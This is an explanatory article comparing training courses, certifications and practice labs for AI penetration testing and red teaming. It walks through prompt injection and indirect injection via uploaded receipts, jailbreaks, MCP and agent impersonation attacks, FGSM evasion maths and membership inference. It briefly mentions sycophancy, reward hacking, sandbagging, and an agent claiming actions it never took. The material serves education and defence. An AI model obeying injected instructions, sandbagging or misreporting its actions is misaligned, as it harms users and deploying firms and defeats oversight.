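# Training courses and certifications for AI penetration testing and red teaming

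## What AI security testing involves, and how training became certification

AI security testing means attacking an AI system, with its owner's permission, to find weaknesses before hostile attackers do. It draws on two older activities. In penetration testing, hired specialists try to break into computer systems. In adversarial machine learning, researchers study how an attacker can fool a model, corrupt its training data or extract secrets from it. Chatbots built on large language models (LLMs, programs that generate text by predicting what comes next) have brought the two together, because they are both models and company software. Training companies and certification bodies now sell courses and exams in attacking these systems, and most of the exams date from 2026.

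### One chatbot and its layers

Suppose a travel insurer's website has a chatbot that customers use to ask what their policy covers, send in receipts and doctors' letters, and open claims. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) describes most AI systems as one or more models inside many layers of traditional software. The insurer's chatbot is built that way, though it looks like one program to the customer.

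It is built around an LLM, which the insurer probably rents from an AI developer. The insurer gives the model standing instructions, such as to discuss only travel insurance. The model receives these instructions and the customer's messages in the same stream of text and has no dependable way to tell them apart, so a customer can write a message that overrides the instructions. Testers call this prompt injection. They usually call it a jailbreak when the aim is to obtain content that the developer trained the model to refuse.

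The model has no information about this insurer's policies, so the chatbot searches a document store and passes the relevant extracts to the model along with the question. This design is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Its weakness is that the extracts reach the model as text, just as the question does. If an attacker hides instructions in an uploaded receipt, the model may follow them weeks later, when a claims clerk asks for a summary of the file. This is called indirect prompt injection because the instructions arrive through a document rather than the conversation.

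Because the chatbot can open claims as well as answer questions, it is an AI agent, which is a language model that uses tools and works through several steps, choosing each one based on the last. The typical weakness of agents is excessive authority. If the insurer lets the agent approve refunds without a human check, a successful injection costs the insurer money instead of only producing an embarrassing reply.

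The agent sends requests to the claims database through a connection. Many companies build this connection on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard released in late 2024 for linking models to tools and data. A careless developer may give the connection a single account that can access every customer's records. Someone logged in as one policyholder could then prompt the chatbot to fetch another's medical letters.

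AI applications run on ordinary web servers, databases and APIs (the interfaces through which programs call one another). An attacker can use an unpatched server, or an API with no login check, to reach the claims database without interacting with the model.

The topic list for a forthcoming exam from GIAC, the certification body of the SANS Institute training company, covers much the same stack: prompt injection, RAG, agents, MCP servers and APIs. Courses also teach attacks on the model itself. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology provides a common vocabulary for these attacks in its taxonomy (NIST, 2025), which includes poisoning (corrupting the training data), evasion (altering an input so that the model misreads it) and breaches of privacy. Poisoning the training data is more of a concern for the model's developer than for the insurer, because a company that rents its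 model has little control over that data.

Two public frameworks appear in nearly every discussion of the subject. One is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, in which the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit community, ranks the categories of risk its contributors consider most serious in software built on language models. The 2025 edition includes prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information and excessive agency.

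MITRE ATLAS, from the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, is a catalogue of the goals and techniques of attackers who target AI systems. A tester can use it to give each step of an attack a standard label.

### Tests, labs and credentials

A penetration test is an authorised, time-limited attempt to break into or misuse a system, and it ends with a report of the findings. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026) sets out the usual phases. Testers gather information, identify services and entry points, exploit a weakness to gain access, and then extend that access to more powerful accounts and neighbouring machines. On the insurer's site, testers might find out which model the chatbot runs on, list the tools it can call, plant an instruction in a receipt and see how far into the claims system the instruction reaches.

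Red teaming means imitating an adversary who has a particular goal. NIST's glossary defines a red team as a group authorised to emulate a potential attacker against an organisation's defences. Interviews with professional testers in *Understanding Hackers' Work* (2023) show how this differs from penetration testing. In a penetration test of an internal network, the goal is often to control the account that administers every Windows machine. For a red team, that account is only a means to its mission, which might be to reach the payroll. AI red teaming is a looser term that covers security attacks of this kind as well as attempts to make a model produce harmful output, which don't involve breaking into a system.

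The term "offensive AI" causes more confusion. Strictly, it means using AI to attack any system, but two of the credentials below have it in their names and test people on attacking AI.

Learners need somewhere legal to practise, so they use labs, which are deliberately vulnerable systems. A flag is a secret string hidden in a lab, and learners submit it to show that they got in. VulnHub, which offers vulnerable machines for download, and Hack The Box, which hosts machines of graded difficulty, were supplying such targets long before labs included chatbots.

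Finishing a course's labs usually earns a certificate of completion, while a certification requires passing an assessment and often expires. The distinction matters to clients because they have to judge testers they have never met. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CA-8* page reproduces NIST's control on penetration testing, which describes the work as done by teams with "demonstrable skills and experience", and a certification is one way to demonstrate them.

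### The OSCP as a model

Most of the new AI exams resemble the Offensive Security Certified Professional (OSCP) or are defined in contrast to it. The training company OffSec, which owns the OSCP, dates its debut to 2007 in the company history on its page *Build cyber workforce resilience with continuous learning & skill development*. Chatham (2017), in *OSCP Achieved*, quotes OffSec's description of it as the world's first completely hands-on offensive security certification. The OSCP did differ from its competitors in format. *Experiences and Lessons Learned Creating and Validating Concept Inventories for Cybersecurity* (2020) contrasts its 24-hour practical test with well-known exams such as CISSP, Security+ and CEH, which it classes as mostly informational.

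In a practical exam, the candidate attacks live machines instead of, or as well as, answering questions. Under OffSec's current rules, candidates have 23 hours and 45 minutes on a private network while a supervisor watches remotely. Three machines are standalone, and another three form a small company network, for which the candidate receives a username and password, as if an intruder had already stolen them. Each machine holds one or two flags. An ordinary user account can read one kind of flag, but only an administrator can read the other, so the flags show how much access the candidate gained. Candidates need 70 out of 100 points to pass.

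Candidates then have another 24 hours to write a professional report, detailed enough for a competent reader to repeat every attack. Poor documentation can reduce the score for a machine to zero, even if the candidate took it over completely. The report requirement is a large part of the exam's appeal because paying clients receive a report at the end of a real test.

Employers widely recognise the OSCP for entry-level offensive roles, according to SpecterOps' *Getting the Most Value Out of the OSCP* (2025). In Rapid7's *Why a 17 Year Veteran Pen Tester Took the OSCP* (2019), an experienced tester admits taking the exam because management insisted, and suspects the company wanted to show that everyone on its team met a common minimum. Other providers adopted similar exams, and *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (2025) lists the CRTO and CRTP among the certifications that test people through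 flag-hunting challenges.

None of this measures whether people who pass are better testers. The 2020 paper on concept inventories reported that no scientific study was known of the properties of any exam it listed, including the OSCP. The hands-on format spread because of its reputation and the reasonable belief that a day of breaking into machines is harder to fake than a written exam.

OffSec has carried the format over to AI almost unchanged. Its AI exam, the OSAI, is also a 24-hour practical engagement, and OffSec's *Introducing OSAI* (2026) credits the expertise of the people who wrote the OSCP. OffSec had first planned a 48-hour exam, which its *January 2026 Content Platform Update* (2026) still announced. Hack The Box gives candidates a week. Other providers kept only the flags. m8sec's *Certified AI/ML Pentester Review* describes an exam in which candidates extract secret keys from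 AI models and write no report.

### A branch of security or a separate craft

Course designers must decide whom to admit and how much knowledge to assume. Both decisions depend on whether AI red teaming is a branch of cybersecurity or a separate discipline, and experts disagree about which it is.

Sinha and colleagues, most of them at Carnegie Mellon University, argue that AI red teaming is a specialism within cybersecurity. Attackers take the easiest way in, whether that is through the model or the web server, so a team that tests only one of them is not imitating a real attacker, as a red team is meant to. A system can also be unsafe even when each part is safe alone, because of how the parts interact. Sinha and colleagues add that AI red teams mostly lack what security teams have spent decades building, including rules of engagement (what testers may touch, and with what legal protection),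 structured ways of deciding which attackers matter, procedures for disclosing flaws to whoever can fix them, and maintained tools.

They also point to a systematic review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on cyber red teams. All of the AI papers recorded a team exploiting an AI component, and none of the cyber papers did. But none of the AI papers reported agreeing terms with the client beforehand, scanning for weak points or exploiting ordinary software. The review covers only published research, and *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* notes that commercial tests end in confidential reports. Working testers may therefore combine AI and conventional attacks far more often than the literature suggests.

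According to Sinha and colleagues, the opposing camp holds that AI is fundamentally different from ordinary software. Its members want separate centres for disclosing AI flaws and separate bug bounties (payments to outsiders who report flaws). They fear that cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure on a rapidly changing field.

Sinha and colleagues concede much of this. Programmers can often fix a conventional flaw with a small code change, whereas image classifiers remain open to adversarial examples, inputs altered to cause a mistake, after more than a decade of research. AI models fail in ways that people do not predict and often cannot explain afterwards. Security testers do not normally look for some of the harms, such as damage to a user's mental health or help with building weapons, and for these Sinha and colleagues recommend consulting psychologists, chemists or virologists.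 But they argue that cybersecurity has adapted to new technology before, including cloud services and internet-connected devices, and already deals with some flaws that nobody can fully patch.

The case for a specialism is the stronger one for a system like the insurer's chatbot, because the damage comes through tools, permissions and databases, and a tester who can only write clever prompts will miss most of it. The case is much weaker when a developer wants to know whether a model will give dangerous advice to a distressed teenager, because skill at breaking into networks helps very little with that.

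The two views lead to different courses. If AI red teaming is a specialism, a course can take people who already test networks, teach them the AI layers, and have them practise on whole systems under agreed rules. If it is a separate craft, the course should start with how models learn, cover harmful output and failures that appear only in some attempts, and be open to people with no experience of network testing.

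Providers' advertising does not always match their teaching on this point. EC-Council calls AI red teaming "a new discipline" that traditional testing does not cover on the page for its *Certified Offensive AI Security Professional* credential. Yet the credential's modules begin with reconnaissance and scanning and then move on to exploitation, the usual order of a penetration test. EC-Council has a commercial reason to call the discipline new, because it is selling a new credential. OffSec acknowledges the continuity more openly, presenting its course as a combination of proven security methods and AI-specific techniques for people with experience in the field.

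### Launches, 2023 to 2027

- 18 September 2023: SANS Institute (2023) announced GIAC's Machine Learning Engineer certification (GMLE). It concerns the use of machine learning in defence, so it is a forerunner of the AI-testing credentials and not one of them.
- 2025 or earlier: The SecOps Group released the Certified AI/ML Pentester (C-AI/MLPen), an exam with no course attached. The summary in daily.dev's *Certified AI/ML Pentester (C-AI/MLPen) Review* puts the launch in July without giving a year, and Sapariya, in *Certified AI/ML Pentester (C-AI/MLPen) Exam Journey*, gives a candidate's account from 2025.
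- 27 January 2025: Hack The Box (2025) opened its AI Red Teamer learning path, a joint project with Google, with only the first modules ready and no exam.
- 17 February 2026: CompTIA, a large certifier of general IT skills, launched the exam on CompTIA's *SecAI+* page. It covers defending AI systems and using AI in security work more than attacking AI.
- 15 March 2026: EC-Council's programme page gives this launch date for the Certified Offensive AI Security Professional (COASP), which belongs to a suite that EC-Council (2026) had announced on 10 February. The company calls it the first certification built specifically for AI red teamers, a claim that sits awkwardly beside the C-AI/MLPen.
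- 31 March 2026: OffSec released the course for its OSAI credential, with some modules to follow. OffSec's *OSAI Advanced AI Red Teaming AI-300 Pre-Release Offer FAQ* treats the exam as a separate, later release.
- 2 April 2026: Hack The Box added an exam to its learning path, the Certified Offensive AI Expert (COAE), which it announced in Hack The Box's *Be the human element in AI hacking with HTB COAE* (2026).
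- 9 February 2027: GIAC plans to put its AI Penetration Tester certification (GAIPT) on general sale. In early December 2026 it was selling the exam in advance, and only to people who also bought an affiliated course.

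## What the paid courses teach, according to their syllabuses

Four of the new credentials come with a full course in attacking AI systems. OffSec's AI-300 leads to the OSAI, and Hack The Box's AI Red Teamer path leads to the COAE. The SANS Institute's SEC536 prepares students for GIAC's forthcoming GAIPT, and EC-Council's course and credential are both called COASP. The syllabuses are the best public evidence of what these courses contain, but they show only what the providers promise to teach, not how much students learn.

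The providers also publish different amounts of detail. OffSec gives each module a sentence or two in a two-page outline. In *SEC536*, the SANS syllabus, Nethercott and Douglas list the topics and labs of all three sections. EC-Council publishes module outlines and a separate list of exam topics, the *Certified Offensive AI Security Professional (COASP) Exam Blueprint*. Hack The Box describes its modules publicly but keeps most lessons behind a login. In *Hack The Box Academy*, 0xhackerfren, a learner who finished the path, lists what each module contains. A topic missing from OffSec's outline may still come up in the lessons, but a gap in the much longer SANS syllabus is better evidence that the course leaves the topic out.

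### Size, entry requirements and topics

OffSec's *AI-300* has 11 modules, which the company estimates take 50 to 100 hours. Hack The Box's *AI Red Teamer* path has 12 modules, divided into 230 sections. SEC536 lasts three days and has 15 full labs and five short ones. EC-Council's course lasts five days and has ten modules and 30 practical exercises.

All four providers require students to know security already, treating AI red teaming as a specialism within it, even though EC-Council's advertising suggests otherwise. OffSec asks for solid cybersecurity fundamentals but only basic familiarity with AI, and EC-Council asks for three years' experience in security. SANS expects students to be comfortable with web security and treats AI knowledge as helpful but optional. Hack The Box starts with 49 sections on how AI works and how to build small models, but its later modules are written for learners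 who already know web attacks such as SQL injection (slipping database commands into an input).

The table compares the published outlines. "Not listed" means that the topic does not appear in them.

| Topic | AI-300 (OffSec) | AI Red Teamer (Hack The Box) | SEC536 (SANS) | COASP (EC-Council) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Own module | Part of the prompt injection module | Own lab | Own module |
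| Prompt injection | Part of the agents module | Own module | Own lab, plus one on jailbreaks | Own module |
| RAG | Own module, plus one on embeddings | Not listed | Part of section 1, with a lab on poisoned memory and context | Practical exercise |
| Agents and MCP | Three modules | MCP is a large part of one module; agents get less space | One lab on each | Own module on agents; MCP not listed |
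| Adversarial machine learning | Attacks on embeddings; tampered data and models | Five modules | Labs on image evasion and model theft | Two modules |
| Supply chain | Own module | Parts of two modules | In the course description only | Shares a module with infrastructure |
| Infrastructure | Own module | Part of one module | Much of section 2 | Shares a module with supply chain |
| Alignment failures | Not listed | Not listed | Two labs | Bias testing, in the exam topics |
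| Defence | Not listed | Own module, plus part of the privacy module | Alongside each attack | In every module |
| Reporting | Not listed as a module | Not listed as a module | Explaining findings to executives; no lab | Part of one module |

### Attacks on a company network that contains AI

OffSec treats AI as one part of a company's computer systems. Its labs simulate environments where AI runs alongside traditional infrastructure, and learners work with cloud services and databases as well as language models. The modules roughly follow the stages of a penetration test. Learners first locate AI applications and exposed services, then attack agents, document stores and servers. They finish with a simulated engagement against a whole company environment. Two module descriptions mention staying hidden from defenders, which is more typical of red teaming than of ordinary penetration testing.

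No module is about moving from one ordinary machine to another. OffSec probably expects experienced students to have that skill already, so the course's emphasis on company networks shows mainly in its labs and final exercise.

Three of the 11 modules cover agents and their connections. One of them is about systems where several agents pass work to one another. Suppose the travel insurer used one agent to read receipts and another to approve payments. An attacker who impersonated the first agent could tell the second that a forged receipt was genuine. The attacker would not need to get past the second model's refusals, because a message approving a receipt looks routine. OffSec lists impersonation, altered messages and corrupted workflows among the attacks students practise.

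Hack The Box devotes less space to this area, but its module on applications includes a detailed introduction to MCP. The module, *Attacking AI* by the pseudonymous vautia, distinguishes security flaws in MCP servers from the danger of connecting to a malicious server. EC-Council has a full module on agents and covers attacks on tools and plugins, but does not name MCP in its outlines or exam topics.

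OffSec's module on embeddings has no close equivalent in the other courses. Embeddings are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. A RAG system compares them to find the passages most relevant to a question. People can't read the numbers as text, so a developer may protect them less carefully than the original documents. In an inversion attack, the attacker reconstructs some of the original text from the embeddings. An attacker who stole the insurer's embeddings could use this to expose the contents of doctors' letters.

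The supply chain is everything a company takes from outside to build its AI system, such as datasets, ready-made models and software packages. OffSec teaches how attackers tamper with these before the company uses them. Hack The Box's module on data covers saved model files, some of which can run code when opened, so a downloaded model may infect the computer of an engineer who tries it. EC-Council gives supply-chain attacks 15% of its exam, more than any other topic group.

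### The mathematics of attacks on models

Hack The Box spends far more time on the model itself. Its path has 63 sections on evasion, 25 on attacks through data and 21 on privacy, which together make up nearly half the total. The modules most relevant to the insurer's chatbot cover prompt injection, model output and the surrounding application, and have 40 sections in total.

The evasion modules begin with spam filters and image classifiers. PandaSt0rm, who wrote them, explains in *AI Evasion* that the mechanics of classifiers are easy to observe and measure, and that the intuition carries over to language models. In one exercise, learners build a filter for text messages and then get spam past it by adding harmless words. The filter treats each word as a separate piece of evidence, so enough words typical of genuine messages outweigh the suspicious ones. Learners try this both with full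 knowledge of the filter and with only a limited number of queries to it.

The path then moves on to calculus. A small example shows the kind of reasoning involved. Suppose the insurer screens claims with a linear classifier, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant called the bias. It flags a claim as suspicious if the total is above zero. A claim has the inputs 0.5, 0.2 and 0.4. The weights are 2, −1 and 0.5, and the bias is −0.7. The score is:

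(2 × 0.5) + (−1 × 0.2) + (0.5 × 0.4) − 0.7 = 0.3

The classifier therefore flags the claim. Now suppose a fraudster can change each input by up to 0.1 and wants to bring the score below zero. Lowering an input with a positive weight reduces the score, and so does raising an input with a negative weight. The fraudster therefore moves every input by 0.1 against the sign of its weight, which gives 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The score falls by:

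0.1 × (2 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.35

The new score is −0.05, and the claim goes through.

This is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. A gradient shows how strongly a result responds to a small change in each input. For the score of a linear classifier, the gradient is simply the list of weights. In a neural network it varies with the input, and an attacker who has the model can calculate it. The general method uses the gradient of the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's answer is. It moves every input by the same small amount, ε, in whichever direction increases the loss:

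altered input = original input + ε × sign(gradient of the loss)

The attack needs only one gradient calculation and one step. *FGSM and PGD*, by jeffliulab, traces it to a 2014 paper and credits the AI researcher Ian Goodfellow.

Changes too small to notice can alter a model's output because their effects add up. If an image had 10,000 inputs with weights averaging 0.5 in size, changing each input by 0.001 in the direction that lowers the score would lower it by 5. PandaSt0rm gives the example of a handwritten 7 that a model confidently reads as a 2 after a change of less than 1%.

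Learners also study DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that reverses a decision. In the claims example, that distance is the score divided by the length of the list of weights, taken as a vector:

0.3 ÷ √(2² + 1² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.13

The FGSM step, measured the same way, was about 0.17 long, so it changed the claim more than necessary. A neural network's decision boundary is curved, so DeepFool has to repeat the estimate several times. Testers can use the resulting distance to measure how fragile a decision is.

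Another module teaches attacks that change as few inputs as possible, which PandaSt0rm considers more realistic when an attacker can change only a few pixels or words. The fraudster could bring the score to −0.02 by lowering only the first input, from 0.5 to 0.34. That would suit someone who can falsify one field of a claim but not the other two.

The privacy module includes membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. Models tend to be more confident about examples they were trained on. The attacker trains imitation models on known data to learn how confidence differs between examples that were in the training data and those that weren't, then checks the target model for the same difference. 0xhackerfren points out that if a hospital had trained a model only on cancer patients, finding someone's record in the training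 data would reveal that they had cancer.

How much of this mathematics a tester needs depends on the client. The insurer rents its language model, so it probably cannot give testers access to the gradients. Testers could prepare an attack on a similar model of their own, because altered inputs that work on one model often work on others. But planting an instruction in a receipt, or exploiting a database account with too much access, does not require calculus. The mathematics is more useful for testing systems that recognise images or detect fraud and malware.

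Gradient-based attacks are also relevant to chatbots. EC-Council's exercise on automated jailbreaks includes GCG, which uses gradients to search for text that overcomes a model's refusals. Students on that course also carry out FGSM attacks on image classifiers. Hack The Box teaches FGSM too, and gives the underlying mathematics much more space.

### Application interfaces and alignment failures

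SANS concentrates on what surrounds the model, including chat windows, APIs and filters. Some labs in SEC536 cover familiar web flaws that take a new form in a chatbot. One is stored cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a harmful script into text that a website saves and displays later. If the insurer's chatbot repeated such a script, the script could be saved in the transcript and run in a claims clerk's browser when the clerk opened the conversation. Another lab covers mass assignment, in which an API accepts fields that aren't on the customer's form, such as one that makes an ordinary user an administrator.

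Students also learn denial of wallet, which means running up a company's bill for using a model, and how to infer hidden instructions from small differences in response time. Hack The Box's path overlaps with SANS here. Its module *LLM Output Attacks*, by vautia, teaches that an application should treat text from a model as untrusted, just like text from a user.

SEC536 is the only one of the four courses with labs on alignment failures, in which a model behaves in ways its developers did not intend. One such failure is sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user. If a customer kept insisting that the policy covered skiing accidents, a sycophantic chatbot might agree, and the insurer could face a dispute over the claim. The syllabus also includes reward hacking, where a model scores well in training by exploiting flaws in the scoring, and sandbagging, where a model performs below its real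 ability in a test. Nethercott and Douglas promise a method of probing for each failure.

That is ambitious for a three-day course. Even if students spent all 18 hours on the 15 full labs, they would have only 72 minutes for each. Sandbagging is hard to detect even for researchers with full access to a model, and testers of a customer chatbot usually have much less access. The exam is less demanding on this subject, since GIAC requires only that candidates be "familiar with common alignment issues". Sycophancy looks like the most practical of these topics for commercial work, because a tester can provoke it in an ordinary conversation and show the client the transcript.

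More generally, the course teaches that safety training should not replace access control. Nethercott and Douglas call alignment a "probability adjustment", meaning that it makes a refusal more likely but doesn't guarantee one. If the claims database checks who is asking, it can block a request for another customer's letters however persuasive the attacker's prompt is.

### Hardening and incident response

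EC-Council teaches defence alongside attack, and all ten of its module outlines include some form of protection. In the module on training data, for example, students poison a dataset and plant hidden triggers in a model, then learn how to safeguard the process that produced the model. The ninth module covers testing, evaluation and hardening (making a system more difficult to attack). The tenth covers incident response and forensics, and no other course in the comparison has a module on these. After an attack on the insurer, forensics would mean using the chatbot's logs to find which receipt carried the hidden instruction and which claims it affected.

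The other courses handle defence differently. Hack The Box has a 21-section module on it, which covers filters for prompts and answers, and adversarial training, in which developers train a model on example attacks to make it more resistant. SANS links each attack to the design decisions and controls that would have stopped it. OffSec's outline lists nothing on defence, but it is too brief to show that the lessons omit the subject. If they do, that could be a practical weakness, since clients normally expect a penetration test report to recommend fixes.

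The main reason for caution about EC-Council's course is its breadth. It covers ten modules in five days, or half a day for each, and the brochure names 27 tools. Students may try many tools without becoming proficient in them.

The exam topics also differ from the modules. EC-Council divides the exam into five areas, and incident response is not one of them, though it appears within others. Governance and defensive engineering together make up 16% of the exam, about the same as supply-chain attacks alone. The exam may also cover material that the module outlines do not mention, including the US Department of Defense's ethical principles for AI and safety standards for military systems, aircraft software and road vehicles. Anyone choosing the course for the credential would benefit from reading both the exam topics and the module outlines.

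### Courses on attacking with AI, and on defending it

SANS also sells SEC535, which has a similar title to SEC536 but teaches students to attack with AI rather than to attack AI systems. *SEC535*, by Nethercott, lists 14 labs. Students use AI to gather information about a company, write phishing emails, clone voices for fraudulent phone calls, exploit websites and write malware. The targets are mainly employees and conventional computers.

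SEC535 and SEC536 are easy to confuse because they share much of their vocabulary. In SEC535, RAG powers an assistant that helps the tester interpret network scans, while SEC536 students poison a RAG system to make it leak documents. Students jailbreak models in both courses, in SEC535 to get help with malware and in SEC536 to show that the models' safeguards fail.

SEC535 prepares students for the GIAC Offensive AI Analyst (GOAA) certification. GIAC also recognises the difference, since it expects candidates to "distinguish between adversarial and offensive AI". A GOAA holder has shown knowledge of AI-assisted phishing, malware and reconnaissance, which is little evidence that they could test the insurer's chatbot.

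CompTIA's SecAI+ is broader and mostly defensive. The official exam objectives (CompTIA, 2025) assign 40% of the exam to securing AI systems, 24% to using AI in security work, 19% to governance and compliance, and 17% to basic concepts. They list about twenty attacks and other problems, including prompt injection, data poisoning and model theft. Candidates have to analyse evidence of an attack and suggest controls against it, but they do not have to carry one out. The objectives cover MCP servers as tools that help security staff, not as targets.

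This makes SecAI+ better suited to someone who runs or protects the insurer's chatbot than to someone hired to break into it. An operator or defender could use it to understand a tester's findings and decide what to fix.

### Thin coverage and omissions

Reporting gets more attention in the exams than in the lessons. Hack The Box's *Introducing the new HTB Certified Offensive AI Expert (HTB COAE)* states that candidates must write a commercial-grade technical report, but none of the path's 12 modules is about writing one. For AI-300, training partner Ensign InfoSecurity's *Certified Training for AI Red Teaming* says students will learn to document their findings, but OffSec's own outline has no module on this. EC-Council covers reporting in both a module and its exam topics.

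Measuring how often an attack works is a more serious gap, because language models are less predictable than most software. *Prompt Injection Attacks*, by vautia, notes that the same prompt may produce a different response each time. Suppose a hidden instruction in a receipt succeeds in one attempt out of five. A tester who tries it once will miss it 80% of the time, while ten independent attempts will reveal it at least once about 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Retesting has the same problem. After the insurer changes its chatbot, the attack would fail five times in a row about a third of the time (0.8⁵) even if the change had done nothing.

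The syllabuses include some measurement. Hack The Box teaches learners to evaluate attacks on classifiers, and DeepFool produces a numerical measure of robustness. SANS promises to give the measured success rate of each jailbreak technique. Those rates show how well a technique has worked elsewhere, but students would still need to measure it on a client's system. EC-Council lists "trustworthiness measurement" and validation procedures among its exam topics but does not explain what they involve. None of the four outlines mentions how many times to repeat a prompt attack or how to report the uncertainty in the result.

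Coverage of harmful output is also uneven. OffSec has no module on it. SANS teaches jailbreaks, bias and sycophancy, but its syllabus does not list the kinds of harmful content a tester should look for. EC-Council includes misinformation and lists two tools for checking whether a model treats groups of people fairly. Hack The Box covers the topic most fully, with material on hate speech campaigns and misinformation, including how to detect and limit them.

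No outline mentions conversations with users at risk of suicide or requests for help with building weapons. None mentions working with psychologists, chemists or other outside experts, as Sinha and colleagues recommend. A short lesson would not be difficult to add. TCM Security, another training company, has a five-minute video on testing for harmful output in its AI course, though that is only long enough for an introduction.

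EC-Council says its first module covers the fundamentals of scoping, which means agreeing with the client what testers may attack. Hack The Box's *Introduction to Red Teaming AI*, by vautia, warns that a badly drawn scope may exclude the connections between components, where many flaws arise. The SANS syllabus for SEC536 doesn't mention scoping, but SANS recommends first taking its general penetration testing course, which covers how to conduct a test. OffSec's closest topic is threat modelling, which means working out what an attacker would want and how they might reach it. This can inform the scope but doesn't establish what the client has authorised.

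None of the four outlines explicitly includes legal permission to test. EC-Council's exam topics include legal context, but it concerns US Department of Defense data policy. SEC535, the course on attacking with AI, lists legal and ethical considerations in its section on social engineering. Students may have learned the basics of permission in general penetration testing courses, but permission is more complicated for AI systems. The insurer can authorise an attack on its own database, but the language model runs on the AI developer's servers, and many jailbreak attempts might break the developer's terms of use. Testers would need to check those terms before they start, and might need the developer's consent as well as the insurer's.

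## Free labs, learning platforms and university courses

People can learn much of what the paid courses teach without buying a certification. Security companies run free practice labs that open in a browser, and Microsoft and NVIDIA have turned their conference classes into cheaper self-study material. Some universities teach the subject in their computer science courses. But learners have to assemble the material themselves, and it rarely earns them a credential employers can rely on.

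### How a practice lab works

Perhaps the simplest example is Gandalf, a browser game from Lakera, a Swiss AI security company. According to Lakera's *Who is Gandalf*, it began as an internal hackathon in which one team tried to protect a password held by a language model and another tried to extract it. In the public game, players can send the model as many messages as they like, and they pass a level by obtaining its password. In ITWeb's *Duelling with Gandalf the gatekeeper* (2026), a journalist passed level one by asking for the password outright. From level two the model has instructions to keep the secret, and later levels add further defences. *YOU TOO SHALL PASS*, by rachlllg, describes seven levels and a bonus eighth that recreates the hackathon.

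Most labs consist of something to protect, such as a password, a model with access to it, and a program that checks whether the learner got it. The designer makes a level harder by adding defences around the model, such as a filter that blocks any reply containing the password. The learner then has to get the password in a form that the filter doesn't recognise, and learns how little a filter for exact words can stop.

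PortSwigger, which makes the web-testing program Burp Suite, has an online academy that *Burp Web Academy Web LLM Attacks* (secdroid, 2025) describes as free. Four of its labs involve chatbots on websites. *Walkthrough* (yashfren) lists their subjects as excessive agency, flaws in the APIs that the model can call, indirect prompt injection, and websites that trust the model's output too much. In one lab, the chatbot can run database commands, and the learner has to use it to delete another customer's account. In another, the learner plants text in a product review and waits for a customer to ask the chatbot about that product. The travel insurer's chatbot has the same weakness if it reads instructions hidden in receipts.

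The accompanying lesson, PortSwigger's *Web LLM attacks*, teaches a method learners can use on other systems. They identify the model's direct and indirect inputs, work out which data and APIs it can access, and then test those for weaknesses.

### How a lab decides whether an attack worked

A fixed flag is the simplest check, because a program only has to compare the learner's answer with the right one. The check is instant, takes little computing power and treats every learner alike. It also catches false successes, since language models sometimes invent a plausible password instead of revealing the real one. Crucible, a free collection of challenges from the AI security company Dreadnode, uses a stronger version. According to *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025), it verifies solutions with cryptographically signed tokens, which learners cannot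 forge.

Other labs check what happened to the system. The PortSwigger labs described above end when the other customer's account has been deleted. Dreadnode's *Release Notes* (2026) describe a similar check for agents, which looks for a particular tool call with the details the attacker intended. On the insurer's site, such a check could look for a refund request with the attacker's bank account in it, which a program can do without interpreting any prose.

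Many harmful outputs leave no such trace. In Lakera's *Tongue Tied Gandalf*, the player has to make the model discuss a forbidden topic, so there is no password to compare. A person or a program has to read the reply and decide whether it counts. Human reviewers did this in Microsoft's class at the Black Hat security conference, using a scoring program that also let them send feedback. A panel of judges assessed the flaws submitted to a contest at the hacker conference DEF CON, according to *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge* from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. But human reviewers are too slow and expensive for a lab that thousands of people use at all hours.

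A second language model can act as the judge instead. It receives the conversation and a description of success, and returns a verdict or a score. Unlike a string comparison, it can recognise a forbidden answer however the model words it. But if an agent claims to have issued a refund without calling the refund tool, a judge that reads only the conversation may wrongly count the refund as issued. In October 2026, Dreadnode stopped one of its automated attacks from recording a critical finding based only on what the agent said. The attack now requires evidence that the agent used a privileged tool.

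Judges can also disagree. When Mulla and colleagues asked two models which practice sessions on Crucible were automated, Claude 3.7 picked out 580 and GPT-4o picked out 881. Although this task differed from grading attacks, the gap shows how much a result can depend on the choice of judge. A fixed flag is more dependable when the goal can be reduced to revealing a secret or triggering an action, but grading is usually less certain in labs on harmful output.

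### Why the same prompt can succeed and then fail

A language model gives every possible next word a score, turns the scores into probabilities and usually picks a word at random according to them. (Strictly, it works with tokens, which may be parts of words.) A setting called temperature controls how strongly the model favours high scores:

probability of a word ∝ e^(score ÷ temperature)

Suppose a lab's model could begin its reply with "Sorry", which scores 2, or "Sure", which scores 1. At a temperature of 1, it would begin with "Sorry" 73% of the time and "Sure" 27% of the time. The model then continues from what it has already written, so a reply that begins with "Sure" is more likely to go on to reveal the password. Two learners could therefore send identical messages and get opposite results.

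At a temperature of 0.5, the chance of "Sure" falls to 12%, and at 0.2 it is below 1%. A designer can therefore make a lab more consistent by lowering the temperature. But the lab then behaves less like a deployed chatbot with a higher temperature, and an attack that would work on the chatbot one time in four may almost never work in the lab.

PortSwigger's *Exploiting insecure output handling in LLMs* warns learners that the labs use a live model, so they may need to rephrase a prompt even when following the published solution. Players noticed inconsistency in Gandalf early on. One complained in a comment on security expert Bruce Schneier's July 2023 post about the game, *Practice Your Security Prompting Skills*, that the model contradicted itself about which letters the password contained.

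Some providers avoid the problem by simulating the model with a program that always gives the same reply to the same input. Max Robertson, an engineer at the training platform TryHackMe, argues in its article *AI risk doesn't care what your job title is* that this leaves out what makes AI security difficult. TryHackMe has an interest in the argument because it advertises its live models, but Robertson is right about experienced learners, who need to learn that one refusal proves very little. For a beginner's first lesson, a simulation has the advantage that a correct answer always works.

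Mulla and colleagues report that Dreadnode replaced the models behind some Crucible challenges when suppliers retired them or released better ones, so someone following an old walkthrough may be attacking a different model from the one the walkthrough was written for.

### What the main platforms offer

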